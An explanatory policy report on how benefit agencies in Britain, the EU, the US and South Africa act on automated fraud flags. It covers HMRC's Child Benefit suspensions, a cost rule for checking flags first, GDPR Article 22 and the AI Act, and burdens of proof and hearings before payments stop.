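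The biggest change for families is that their payments no longer stop when HMRC sends the first letter. They have a month to reply. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides. It now asks for two items of evidence instead of four: bank statements and travel documents. Since April, people have been able to send these online.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, of which almost half were ineligible. Marks takes the increase from 39% in the first rollout as a sign that the targeting has improved. Most of the difference is due to the 5,327 PAYE cases in the first rollout. Without them, its ineligible share would also be about 50%. The new figure may still rise, though, because ineligible cases took longer to close last time.

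HMRC has since made the exercise part of its normal work. Marks expects the savings to be lower than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to look further back for absences. That would deliberately repeat the change made by accident in 2025, but with a safeguard for people who left and returned before they claimed.

The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025. The Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs examine value for money, announced another inquiry in *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) and invited evidence until 3 July 2026. The committee does not appear to have published any findings yet.

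### A rule for when to check first

Each upfront check takes staff time, and some checks clear people who should not be cleared. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- **r** is the share of all flags that the check rightly clears.
- **h** is the cost of a wrongful enquiry, to the agency and the claimant together.
- **c** is the cost of one check.
- **f** is the share of all flags that the check wrongly clears.
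- **L** is the loss on each wrongly cleared claim, because the agency goes on paying it.

The agency pays c for every flag. In return it avoids h on the flags it rightly clears, but loses L on those it wrongly clears. An upfront check therefore pays when

r × h > c + f × L.

The rule doesn't depend on precision, the share of flags that are correct. Checking flags with high precision could be worthwhile if the check takes little work and mistakes do serious harm, while checking flags with low precision could waste time if the records consulted don't distinguish eligible people from ineligible ones.

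HMRC's figures give some of these values. Its PAYE check cleared 22% of the rollout's matches, so r and f together are 0.22. The estimated savings of £60 million came from about 9,500 ineligible claims, which makes L roughly £6,300. That equals 2.7 years of benefit for a family with two children, so HMRC must be assuming that many payments would otherwise have continued for a long time.

The remaining figures are assumptions, because nobody has published what a check or a wrongful enquiry costs. Suppose a PAYE check takes 20 minutes of an officer's time at £30 an hour, so c is £10. Suppose also that a wrongful enquiry takes two hours of staff time (£60) and five hours of the claimant's time, valued at £12 an hour (£60). Another £80 for the late bills, borrowing and worry caused by several weeks without the money, which HMRC later repays, brings h to £200.

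Finally, suppose that out of 1,000 flags the check clears 220 people, two of them wrongly. Then

r × h = 0.218 × £200 = £43.60

c + f × L = £10 + 0.002 × £6,300 = £22.60.

The check would produce a net gain of £21 per flag, or about £500,000 over 23,794 flags. Its direct cost would be about £238,000, or 0.4% of the savings HMRC claimed.

The result is very sensitive to wrong clearances because each one costs as much as 31 wrongful enquiries. With these values, the check costs more than it saves if more than five of the 220 clearances are wrong. If untrained staff got 22 wrong, the right-hand side would rise to almost £149 and the agency would be better off without the check.

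This partly supports HMRC's worry about using temporary staff, but it doesn't show that suspending everybody was sensible. HMRC could have opened fewer cases until experienced staff arrived, and it managed to train the temporary staff in a simpler check within weeks once it had to. A wrong clearance also needn't last for years. If HMRC reviewed cleared claims after 12 months, a mistake over a family with two children would cost about £2,300, and the check could tolerate 13 wrong clearances in every 1,000 flags.

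### What belongs in the cost of a wrongful enquiry

The value of h is the most open to argument. HMRC points out that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. That is about £63 each, and fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families received anything. But the sum is a poor measure of the harm, because people had to show financial loss or distress to be paid, and somebody who has just spent weeks proving where she lives may not want to start another claim.

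HMRC can't calculate how long families waited on average. By the end of December, it had confirmed 12,800 of the eventual 14,400 families as eligible. The other 1,600 or so had by then been under enquiry for about two months or more. A family with two children would have missed roughly £390 in two months.

A wrongful enquiry costs even more when an eligible family never replies. Suppose 5% of wrongly flagged families fail to answer and each loses a year of benefit for two children, worth £2,337. That adds about £117 to the average cost of a wrongful enquiry. An agency that calculates h from its own budget will leave out this loss, and may even count it as a saving.

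Giving notice before suspension lowers the cost of a wrongful enquiry for everyone, including the self-employed people whom a PAYE check can't clear. If a month's notice removed the whole £80 for lost income, h would fall to £120 and the left-hand side of the rule to about £26. The PAYE check would still be worth making, but only just.

Giving a month's notice also costs money, because ineligible people receive another month of benefit. For the 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout, at the rate for two children, that would have come to about £1.8 million. This is 3% of the £60 million saved, or £126 for each of the 14,400 eligible families. Some of the money could be recovered, though collecting debts from people abroad is difficult. The PAYE check could have spared at most 5,327 of the eligible families, while a month's notice would have given all 14,400 a chance to reply while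 they were still being paid.

HMRC had a reason for suspending first. An internal document argued that it would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. This is probably true. A missing payment gets more attention than a letter, and few people had turned up for the telephone interviews that HMRC offered during the pilot. The redesigned process keeps that prompt for people who ignore the first letter, without using it on those who would have answered. (Whether the law lets an agency stop a payment before it has proof is a separate question, which no sum of this kind can settle.)

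### What the travel data saved

The rule is for comparing two ways of running a programme, not for deciding whether to run it. The case for running this one is strong. HMRC had no other reliable way to find people who emigrated without telling it, and regularly asking all 6.9 million families to prove their residence would have burdened far more eligible people than the flags did.

Even the badly run version probably saved more than it cost. If each wrongful enquiry cost £1,000 instead of £200, all 14,400 would cost £14.4 million, against estimated savings of £60 million. The savings estimate assumes that everyone who didn't respond had really left, and it includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in later years. But it would have to be far too high for the costs to exceed the savings.

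The projected return of 14 to 1 is less secure. It came from the pilot, and compared £389 million in savings over five years, including some from smaller exercises, with £28 million in costs. The British government normally looks for at least 3 to 1 from work against fraud and error, so the return could fall a long way and still meet that standard. But the £28 million covered only HMRC's costs, not what families spent on proving their eligibility. HMRC has also yet to add the cost of putting the first rollout right, including more than 22,500 telephone calls. The rollout's first-year savings fell well short of the £128 million HMRC had expected, mainly because it completed fewer enquiries.

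In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee was concerned that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it was using data against fraud appropriately. The committee also accused the government of lacking ambition, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). Fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year, and the government estimates that better data analysis could save up to £6 billion of that. The two complaints are compatible. With the PAYE check, HMRC would have angered fewer families and kept almost all of its savings, at little cost.

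### Michigan in the pandemic

Michigan's unemployment agency later erred in the other direction, by checking too little. In the spring of 2020, five years after it stopped issuing automated fraud findings, it faced a surge in claims as businesses closed. Congress had created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others outside the normal system, and at first let applicants self-certify that they qualified. Michigan relaxed its controls to get money out quickly, and its application form listed grounds for eligibility that federal law didn't recognise.

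The state's auditor general reported in 2021 that the faulty criteria had led to about $3.9 billion in payments to people who were not eligible. Deloitte, a consulting firm hired by the agency, estimated that the state had lost about $8.5 billion to fraud during the pandemic. The two figures measure different things. Many of the people who received the $3.9 billion had given a true answer on the agency's own form.

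The rule helps to explain both the decision and its cost. Paying every claim without a check is the same as clearing every flag, so c is zero and no eligible person waits. This mattered a great deal in April 2020, when h for someone with no wages and no savings was far above £200 or its equivalent in dollars. But f rose to the full share of claims that were wrong, and criminals using stolen identities soon learned that claims weren't being checked. L grew with every payment.

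Eligible people also suffered from this. The agency later wrote to hundreds of thousands of recipients asking them to show again that they qualified, and many faced demands for money they had already spent on rent. A check in the first month would have meant a delay or a refusal rather than a debt a year later.

An agency can pay claims while it verifies them. Suppose it pays $300 a week from the start and verifies each claimant's former work within four weeks. A wrong claim then costs $1,200 before the agency stops it, instead of $12,000 over 40 weeks, and an eligible claimant has money for food while the officer checks. The exception is identity, which is worth checking before the first payment because money sent to a thief's account is rarely recovered.

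## When European and British law treats a flag as the decision

HMRC told auditors that a member of staff had made each of its Child Benefit suspensions, although that person had no better evidence than the travel match. In the European Union and Britain, much of a claimant's protection against automated decisions depends on whether a member of staff really took part in the decision. The law on this has changed in both places since 2025.

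### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit or demanding repayment clearly has legal effects, so an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 will usually argue that an officer made the decision.

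Article 22 of the GDPR allows an automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Legal authorisation matters most for benefits, and its preamble mentions fraud prevention as a possible reason for it. Germany's social security code, for example, lets an agency issue a fully automated decision when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must consider any important facts the claimant provides that the software would miss.

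In 2018 European data protection regulators warned in their guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If somebody routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

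Britain's data protection regulator gave similar advice in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written before Parliament changed the law in 2025. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, and to consider factors beyond the data the software used. That comes close to a duty to verify, because an officer who looks for other factors may find a payslip. But both documents are guidance, and an agency could read "all the relevant data" as the data it already holds.

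### A credit score that was itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first examined the scope of Article 22 closely in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, the company described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

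The Court rejected that division of labour. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability score, and nobody disputed that software had produced this one. The German court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

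The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This could be important in benefits cases, because the people who lose most from a false flag are often those who never answer a letter.

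### An officer who nearly always agrees

Suppose that software in an EU country flags 1,000 benefit claims a month, and an officer stops the payment in 970 of them. On the Court's reasoning, the flag appears to be the decision, because it almost always determines the outcome and the claimant loses an income. The officer's signature wouldn't necessarily change this, since the judgment didn't depend on whether a bank employee had approved the refusals.

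A government could reply that the case involved a credit company, a lender and a borrower, while a benefits agency often raises and decides its own flags. The agency then holds all the information it would need to explain the decision, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. This argument is reasonable, but Article 22 contains no condition about the number of organisations involved. Limiting the judgment in this way would also give someone refused a loan more protection than someone whose rent money has stopped. The argument is weaker still where one public body produces the flags and another acts on them.

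It is also unclear how often officers must follow flags before the law treats a flag as the decision, because the Court set no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A benefits case might involve officers who follow 80% of flags, or who follow nearly all flags about income but few about residence.

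Officers will also agree with most flags if the flags are accurate. If an office upholds 970 of 1,000 flags after phoning every employer, its decisions rest on payroll evidence, and a court should treat it differently from an office that phoned nobody. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice didn't explain how to tell the two apart.

The other open question is whether Article 22 covers flags that only start a review. If the agency keeps paying while it asks for a document, the flag may not affect the claimant significantly enough. The case for applying the article is much stronger if the agency suspends the payment on the day the flag appears.

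A claimant who wins on all these points still does not gain a right to verification. The country can pass a law authorising the automated decision. The CJEU held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision, and must require measures to reduce errors and correct inaccurate data. These safeguards would help a claimant who objects, but they do not require the officer to check the facts, for example by telephoning an employer, before payments stop.

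The GDPR's general requirement that personal data be accurate doesn't cover Denise's case either, because both of her records were accurate and only the inference from them was wrong. A claimant whose income an agency has averaged has a better argument, because the invented monthly figure is itself inaccurate personal data.

### What an explanation has to contain

When a decision is automated, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this means in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was too poor according to an automated assessment.

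The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The company may be able to meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't rule out disclosure whenever trade secrets are at stake.

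This could be very useful to someone in Denise's position. An agency might have to tell her that it would have raised no flag if the software had recorded no warehouse wages after April. She would then know which month was in dispute and which payslip to send. The explanation would be less useful for a risk score, because "your score would be lower if your rent were lower" doesn't identify anything she has reported wrongly.

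The right to an explanation is firmly established only for decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency whose officer genuinely reviews the flag may therefore owe the claimant less explanation than one that leaves the decision to software. The EU's AI Act partly corrects this.

### How the AI Act classifies benefit systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency may still use such a system if it meets the requirements.

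Unlike Article 22, the AI Act still applies when an officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, explain that classification depends on what the system is for, so a supplier can't escape the high-risk category by adding a requirement for human involvement. The Commission also wants regulators to assess linked components together, so that a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts.

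The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, a Commission web page, gives the same examples as the draft guidelines:

| What the software does | Proposed classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications for possible fraud, which an officer then investigates | High-risk | A flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Scores applicants on how likely they are to commit fraud | High-risk | The score influences who receives the benefit |
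| Suggests which officer should handle an application | Outside the benefits category | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Summarises medical reports that the officer must also review | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |

The first row describes most AI flags a benefits agency would use. But these guidelines are still a draft, and the courts decide the final interpretation.

Many flags don't come from AI. The Act's definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that averages annual income, as Australia's did, or lists everyone whose wages differ from those on their claim, would probably fall outside that definition.

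### Duties of the supplier and the agency

The Act requires suppliers of systems within its scope to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. The Act names automation bias as something they should be aware of, but the experiments on officers suggest that awareness alone may not reduce it much.

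The agency that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the agency controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell claimants that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

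Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess how it is likely to affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. Amendments made in 2026 let the body reuse relevant parts of the assessment it has already made under data protection law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must still support employees' understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

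Article 86 of the AI Act gives claimants a right to an explanation when an agency takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful. The claimant can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies even when an officer has carefully reviewed the flag, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated.

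An honest explanation under Article 86 could still be unsatisfactory. For example, "The system identified undeclared wages, and an officer agreed" describes the AI's role and the main element of the decision. The claimant could at least learn from it that nobody had contacted her employer, which is a good basis for an appeal.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The EU adopted the delay in July 2026. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

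| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| A new benefits system put into service from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| An older system whose design changes significantly from that date | Once the design changes |
| An older system used by a public authority, with no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |

A risk model that an agency introduces in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years before the agency has to comply. The delay gives public bodies time to fix or replace old systems, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements, since a significant redesign would make the duties apply sooner.

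It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the duties of suppliers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it gives rights only against "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes a benefits system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists these systems and that this is enough. An agency could answer that no benefits system is legally high-risk yet, and that its older system has until 2030 to comply in any case. Someone who asks for an explanation now would be safer relying on the GDPR as well.

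### SyRI and the right to privacy

The best-known European judgment against a welfare flagging system relied mainly on human rights law. It concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Parliament had passed the legislation behind SyRI without debate, even though the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had criticised how little it restricted the data officials could collect.

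Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how SyRI worked. The participating bodies, which could include the tax authority, the police and local councils, agreed on a risk model with the social affairs ministry and then sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with the model's indicators. It restored identities only in the suspicious cases and passed those to the ministry, which examined them further. The people who remained became the subject of "risk notifications", meaning that they were worth investigating.

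The government kept the models secret but gave a few examples of indicators. One was a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, which might indicate hidden assets but might also come from an inheritance the claimant had already reported. Officials refused to give even parliament the details because they feared that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection.

Six organisations, including a trade union and several privacy groups, challenged the legislation. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague found that it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it decided that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because officials could combine 17 categories of data and the public could not find out how the system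 selected suspects.

The court also thought that a risk notification could significantly affect someone's private life even without direct legal consequences. That supports the view that a flag matters before an officer acts on it, but the court did not decide whether a notification was an automated decision under Article 22.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution against drawing broad conclusions about fraud detection from the judgment, because the court ruled on this particular legislation. A more open system that used less data might have survived. The government did not appeal the first-instance ruling, so no higher court considered the arguments. The case was about secrecy and the scale of the data, so a version of SyRI with published indicators and a narrow set of records could satisfy the judgment and still lead officials to investigate someone who had inherited money.

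### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

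The wording is close to what regulators had already been saying. The larger change is to what happens when nobody was meaningfully involved. Under the old rule, a significant decision made solely by software was unlawful unless an exception applied. The new rule generally allows such decisions, provided that the organisation:

- informs the person about the decision;
- lets the person make representations;
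- provides human intervention on request;
- lets the person contest the decision.

Stricter rules apply when the decision uses sensitive information, such as data about health. An automated decision needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that justifies it. Many benefit claims contain information about illness or disability, so the stricter rules will often matter. But the government may be able to cite the Social Security Act 1998 as legal authority, because it already allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it.

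There is a sensible argument for the British approach. Software can approve a straightforward claim in seconds, and if the law requires an officer to be involved, the officer may just click "accept". An agency that admits its decisions are automated has to tell people so and offer them a proper review. But these safeguards depend on the claimant reading the letter and responding, for example by sending in a payslip, so they do little for somebody who has moved and may not receive it.

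The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations specifying what does and doesn't qualify, and British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, though it doesn't bind them. For now, an agency has to decide whether an officer with ten minutes and a risk score is meaningfully involved. It has some incentive to say yes, because the four safeguards then don't apply.

### Bank data under the 2025 fraud law

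A second British law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, will create many more flags. It became law in December 2025 and allows the Department for Work and Pensions to send banks an "eligibility verification notice". The notice requires them to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit for the benefit. The power initially covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, which is for people whose illness or disability limits how much they can work.

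The bank sends back limited details of the account and its holder, but must not include information about transactions. Ministers assured Parliament that these details would not be treated as proof of wrongdoing and that a member of staff would review a case before changing anyone's benefit.

The value of that assurance depends on what the member of staff looks at. Suppose a Universal Credit claimant has £18,500 in the bank, and the bank correctly reports that she is over the £16,000 limit. But £4,000 of the money is a recent back payment of benefit, which the rules ignore for a year. Her countable savings are £14,500, so she still qualifies, though for a reduced amount.

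The bank's report can't show an officer where the money came from, because a ban that protects claimants' privacy keeps transactions out of it. The department's own payment records would show the £4,000 immediately. But the officer needs to know those records exist and have time to check them, and a promise of human involvement doesn't guarantee either.

An eligibility verification notice produces an inconsistency flag but doesn't verify eligibility. The flags may still be worth having, since some people forget to report savings, others hide them, and the department has no other easy way to find out.

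### A human who consults nothing but the flag

Suppose Denise lives in an EU country and an AI system flags her warehouse wages. The officer is well trained, has full authority to reject the flag, and has rejected several others that week. She spends 20 minutes on the case, reading the wage total and the application and considering whether the software has linked the wrong person. She concludes that Denise hid a job and stops the benefit.

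The officer thought about the case and could have changed the result, so the decision would be hard to call solely automated under Article 22. She would probably pass Britain's test too, and the agency could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act. But everything she read came from the same two records that had produced the flag, and neither showed when Denise left the warehouse. In Australia, the officer who reviewed Deanna Amato's debt changed the amount but likewise didn't ask her employer for payslips.

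American law on computer matching instead requires the agency to independently confirm the disputed fact. The AI Act has a similar requirement for remote biometric systems, such as live facial recognition, but not for benefits. When such a system identifies somebody, the agency generally can't act until at least two competent people have separately verified the identification. Even then, the rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, so both might look at the same blurred photograph.

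The GDPR and the AI Act do not list the evidence needed for each kind of decision, which is understandable because they cover everything from loans to job applications. A duty to establish the facts fits better in benefits law and general administrative law, and some countries have one. German social security authorities must investigate the facts on their own initiative and consider those that favour the claimant. British public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before they decide. Dutch authorities must gather the necessary information about the relevant facts when they prepare a decision.

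These duties apply whether the flag came from AI, a simple data match or a colleague's suspicion, and they still apply when an officer takes part. But a general duty is easy to neglect if the agency's procedures don't tell officers which facts to confirm and where to find them. The Dutch duty was already law when officials stopped childcare benefit for the Eindhoven families without first establishing whether each was entitled to it.

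## Who must prove what, and whether payment continues

German, British and Dutch authorities must investigate the facts before they decide, but some facts remain unknown. Denise's warehouse, for example, may have closed and thrown away its payroll records. The burden of proof determines who loses when a fact is still unknown, and the standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker must be. Both depend on the type of decision, so a flag that justifies asking about a new claim can be far too weak to support a fraud penalty.

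### Four decisions and what each requires

The details differ between countries and programmes, but this is the usual pattern:

| Decision | Who has to prove what | How sure the decision-maker has to be |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | The claimant: that she meets the conditions | More likely than not |
| Stopping or cutting a current benefit | The agency: that the award was wrong or something has changed | More likely than not |
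| Demand for repayment | The agency: that it overpaid, and by how much | More likely than not |
| Fraud penalty | The agency: the false statement and the intent | "Clear and convincing evidence" in SNAP; beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court |

Suppose nobody can find out when Denise left the warehouse. If the question had come up when she applied in May, she could have lost, because she had to show what she earned. In August she already has an award, so the state should lose.

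Renewals make it less clear who must prove what. A SNAP award lasts for a fixed period, and the household must reapply before that period ends. An agency that does not act on a flag until then can shift the burden of proof back to the claimant.

A federal appeals court held in *McCarthy v. Apfel* (2000) that the Social Security Administration must prove both the overpayment and its amount when it seeks repayment. Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden on recipients instead, requiring them to disprove debts calculated from averaged income.

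Britain's highest court took a more practical approach in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). Lady Hale described a benefit claim as a joint inquiry, in which the claimant supplies what she can and the department finds out what it can. If a fact remains unknown, the decision should generally go against the side that didn't do all it reasonably could to discover it. An agency that could have phoned an employer to find out but didn't would therefore generally have the point decided against it.

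A flag's precision is not enough by itself to prove an overpayment. If 60% of an agency's wage flags are right, each flagged claimant was probably overpaid. But if the agency could rely on that probability alone, it would win all of its next 1,000 cases, including about 400 against people it had paid correctly.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out the same puzzle in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in free, yet few people would let the organisers win a judgment against any of them on that basis alone. Scholars still disagree about why. One answer is that the percentage would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Likewise, the 60% would be the same whether Denise left the warehouse in April or July, but the date in the payroll system would differ.

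### The hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A family wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits, and looking for food and rent money leaves little time to fight the decision.

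The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to speak in person and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker, but not a trial. Recipients could bring a lawyer, though the state didn't have to provide one. The decision had to rest only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. On that principle, an agency can't win by pointing to a risk score that it refuses to explain or support.

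Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the ruling by allowing the government to stop a man's disability insurance after a written exchange and hold a full hearing later. Courts now weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Eligibility for disability insurance didn't depend on poverty, and the dispute turned mainly on medical reports, so the Court thought a later hearing and back payment were enough.

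*Goldberg* also does little for people who object to a cut the legislature has made for everyone, since a hearing about their own facts would not help them. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving a benefit.

SNAP's rules are still close to *Goldberg*. A state normally has to send notice at least 10 days before it cuts a benefit. If Denise asks for a hearing within that time, her $410 continues until the decision or the end of her award period, whichever comes first. If she loses, she has to repay what she was not entitled to, so someone who is entitled to the benefit but unsure of winning might let the payment stop.

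### The argument for suspending first

The majority in *Goldberg* accepted that some of the money paid before a hearing would go to ineligible people and that the state would probably never recover it. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. This objection is serious because the people waiting would have no income yet.

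An agency has its strongest case for suspending payments after it has verified the flags. Suppose a hearing takes two months and 100 flagged households each get $410 a month. If 45 of the flags are right and those households are entitled to nothing, continuing to pay costs the state up to $36,900, while suspending everyone withholds $45,100 from the other 55. If independent verification has raised the share of correct flags to 94%, continuing to pay 100 such households costs up to $77,080, while suspending them withholds only $4,920 from eligible people.

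Suspension is easiest to defend when someone appears to have stolen an identity, since the real person isn't receiving the money anyway, and harder when the agency can still find the household next month. HMRC suspended Child Benefit at once for families who seemed to have emigrated, and sent some of them 73 questions, but most were entitled to the money.

An agency can also withhold only the amount in dispute. If Denise's warehouse wages would reduce her $410 benefit by $100, the state risks overpaying her by only $100, and suspending the whole benefit would also withhold the $310 that isn't in dispute.

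### What a usable notice contains

A hearing or a month's grace is worth little to someone who doesn't know what to answer. "We have found a discrepancy in your income" might lead Denise to send her bakery payslips again. A usable notice would contain something like this:

| What the notice has to give | Wording for Denise |
|---|---|
| The records that conflict | Your application lists wages from a bakery. A wage record also lists $1,900 from a warehouse. |
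| Their sources and dates | You signed the application on 12 May. The warehouse reported the wages to the state for April to June. We compared the two on 9 August. |
| The period in question | We need to know whether the warehouse paid you in May or later. |
| What would resolve the conflict | Send your last payslip, or tell us when you left and we will ask the warehouse. |
| How to contest a cut | Call, write or visit us. If you ask for a hearing by 25 August, your payment will continue until the decision, unless your award period ends first. |

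The fourth row matters most to people who keep few papers, because it lets them answer without providing a document. The last row has to include the effect on the payment, because a claimant who learns of the deadline a week late may have lost the money she needs while she appeals.

### Answering a flag that the agency won't explain

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes understanding a decision from being able to contest it. Someone who learns only her risk score has an explanation of sorts, but she can't check the data behind it. Gilman similarly argues that a due process hearing is almost useless if the claimant can't examine the system that flagged her.

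Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, in fields including benefits, housing and employment. Among the cases with a result, people who had at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This doesn't show that access caused the wins, because strong cases attract better lawyers, who are better at obtaining evidence. One researcher also classified all the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to do.

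Agencies answer that disclosing what their software looks for teaches people how to cheat. Dutch officials made this argument when they kept SyRI's indicators secret. The concern is reasonable, because if people know that the software looks for bank deposits above a certain amount, some will ask for their wages in cash.

The agency can keep its method of choosing cases secret and still disclose the facts it relies on against a claimant. Telling Denise that a warehouse reported wages for her does not help her cheat, because if the record is hers, she already knows where she worked. Some facts are exceptions, such as an informant's name or a real person's details that the notice would reveal to an impostor.

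Stewart suggests letting people test a system without seeing inside it. A claimant would change one input, such as the date a job ended, and see whether the result changed. This could expose a mistaken calculation, but fraudsters could use unlimited tests to find answers that avoid a flag. An agency would therefore have to limit tests to the claimant's own case and a few corrections.

### South Africa's bank checks

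South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020. It is the only grant for able-bodied adults of working age who have not paid into an insurance scheme. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with less than R624 a month in income or financial support. Applications are online only and in English.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) reassesses every applicant each month. Software checks the applicant's details against government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance and student aid, and adds up all deposits into their bank account. If the deposits exceed R624, the software refuses that month's grant. The government's lawyer revealed in court that the data were two months old, so the software assessed an October application using August deposits.

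Someone who fails the bank check sees the reason "alternative income source identified", which doesn't identify the deposit. According to May (2026), Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant every month from 2021 until SASSA declined it in January 2023 because of a bank check.

Even applicants who work out which deposit led to the refusal can't explain it on appeal. The regulations bar new evidence at that stage, and the application form has no space for an explanation, so an appeal only repeats the automated checks. From June to October 2022, every appeal against a refusal based on bank data failed. In the 2023/24 financial year, 98% of the 10 million appeals of all kinds failed. Running the same program again on the same deposits would give the same result even if the first was wrong, so the high failure rate doesn't confirm the authorities' claim that the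 checks are good.

### How often the bank check was wrong

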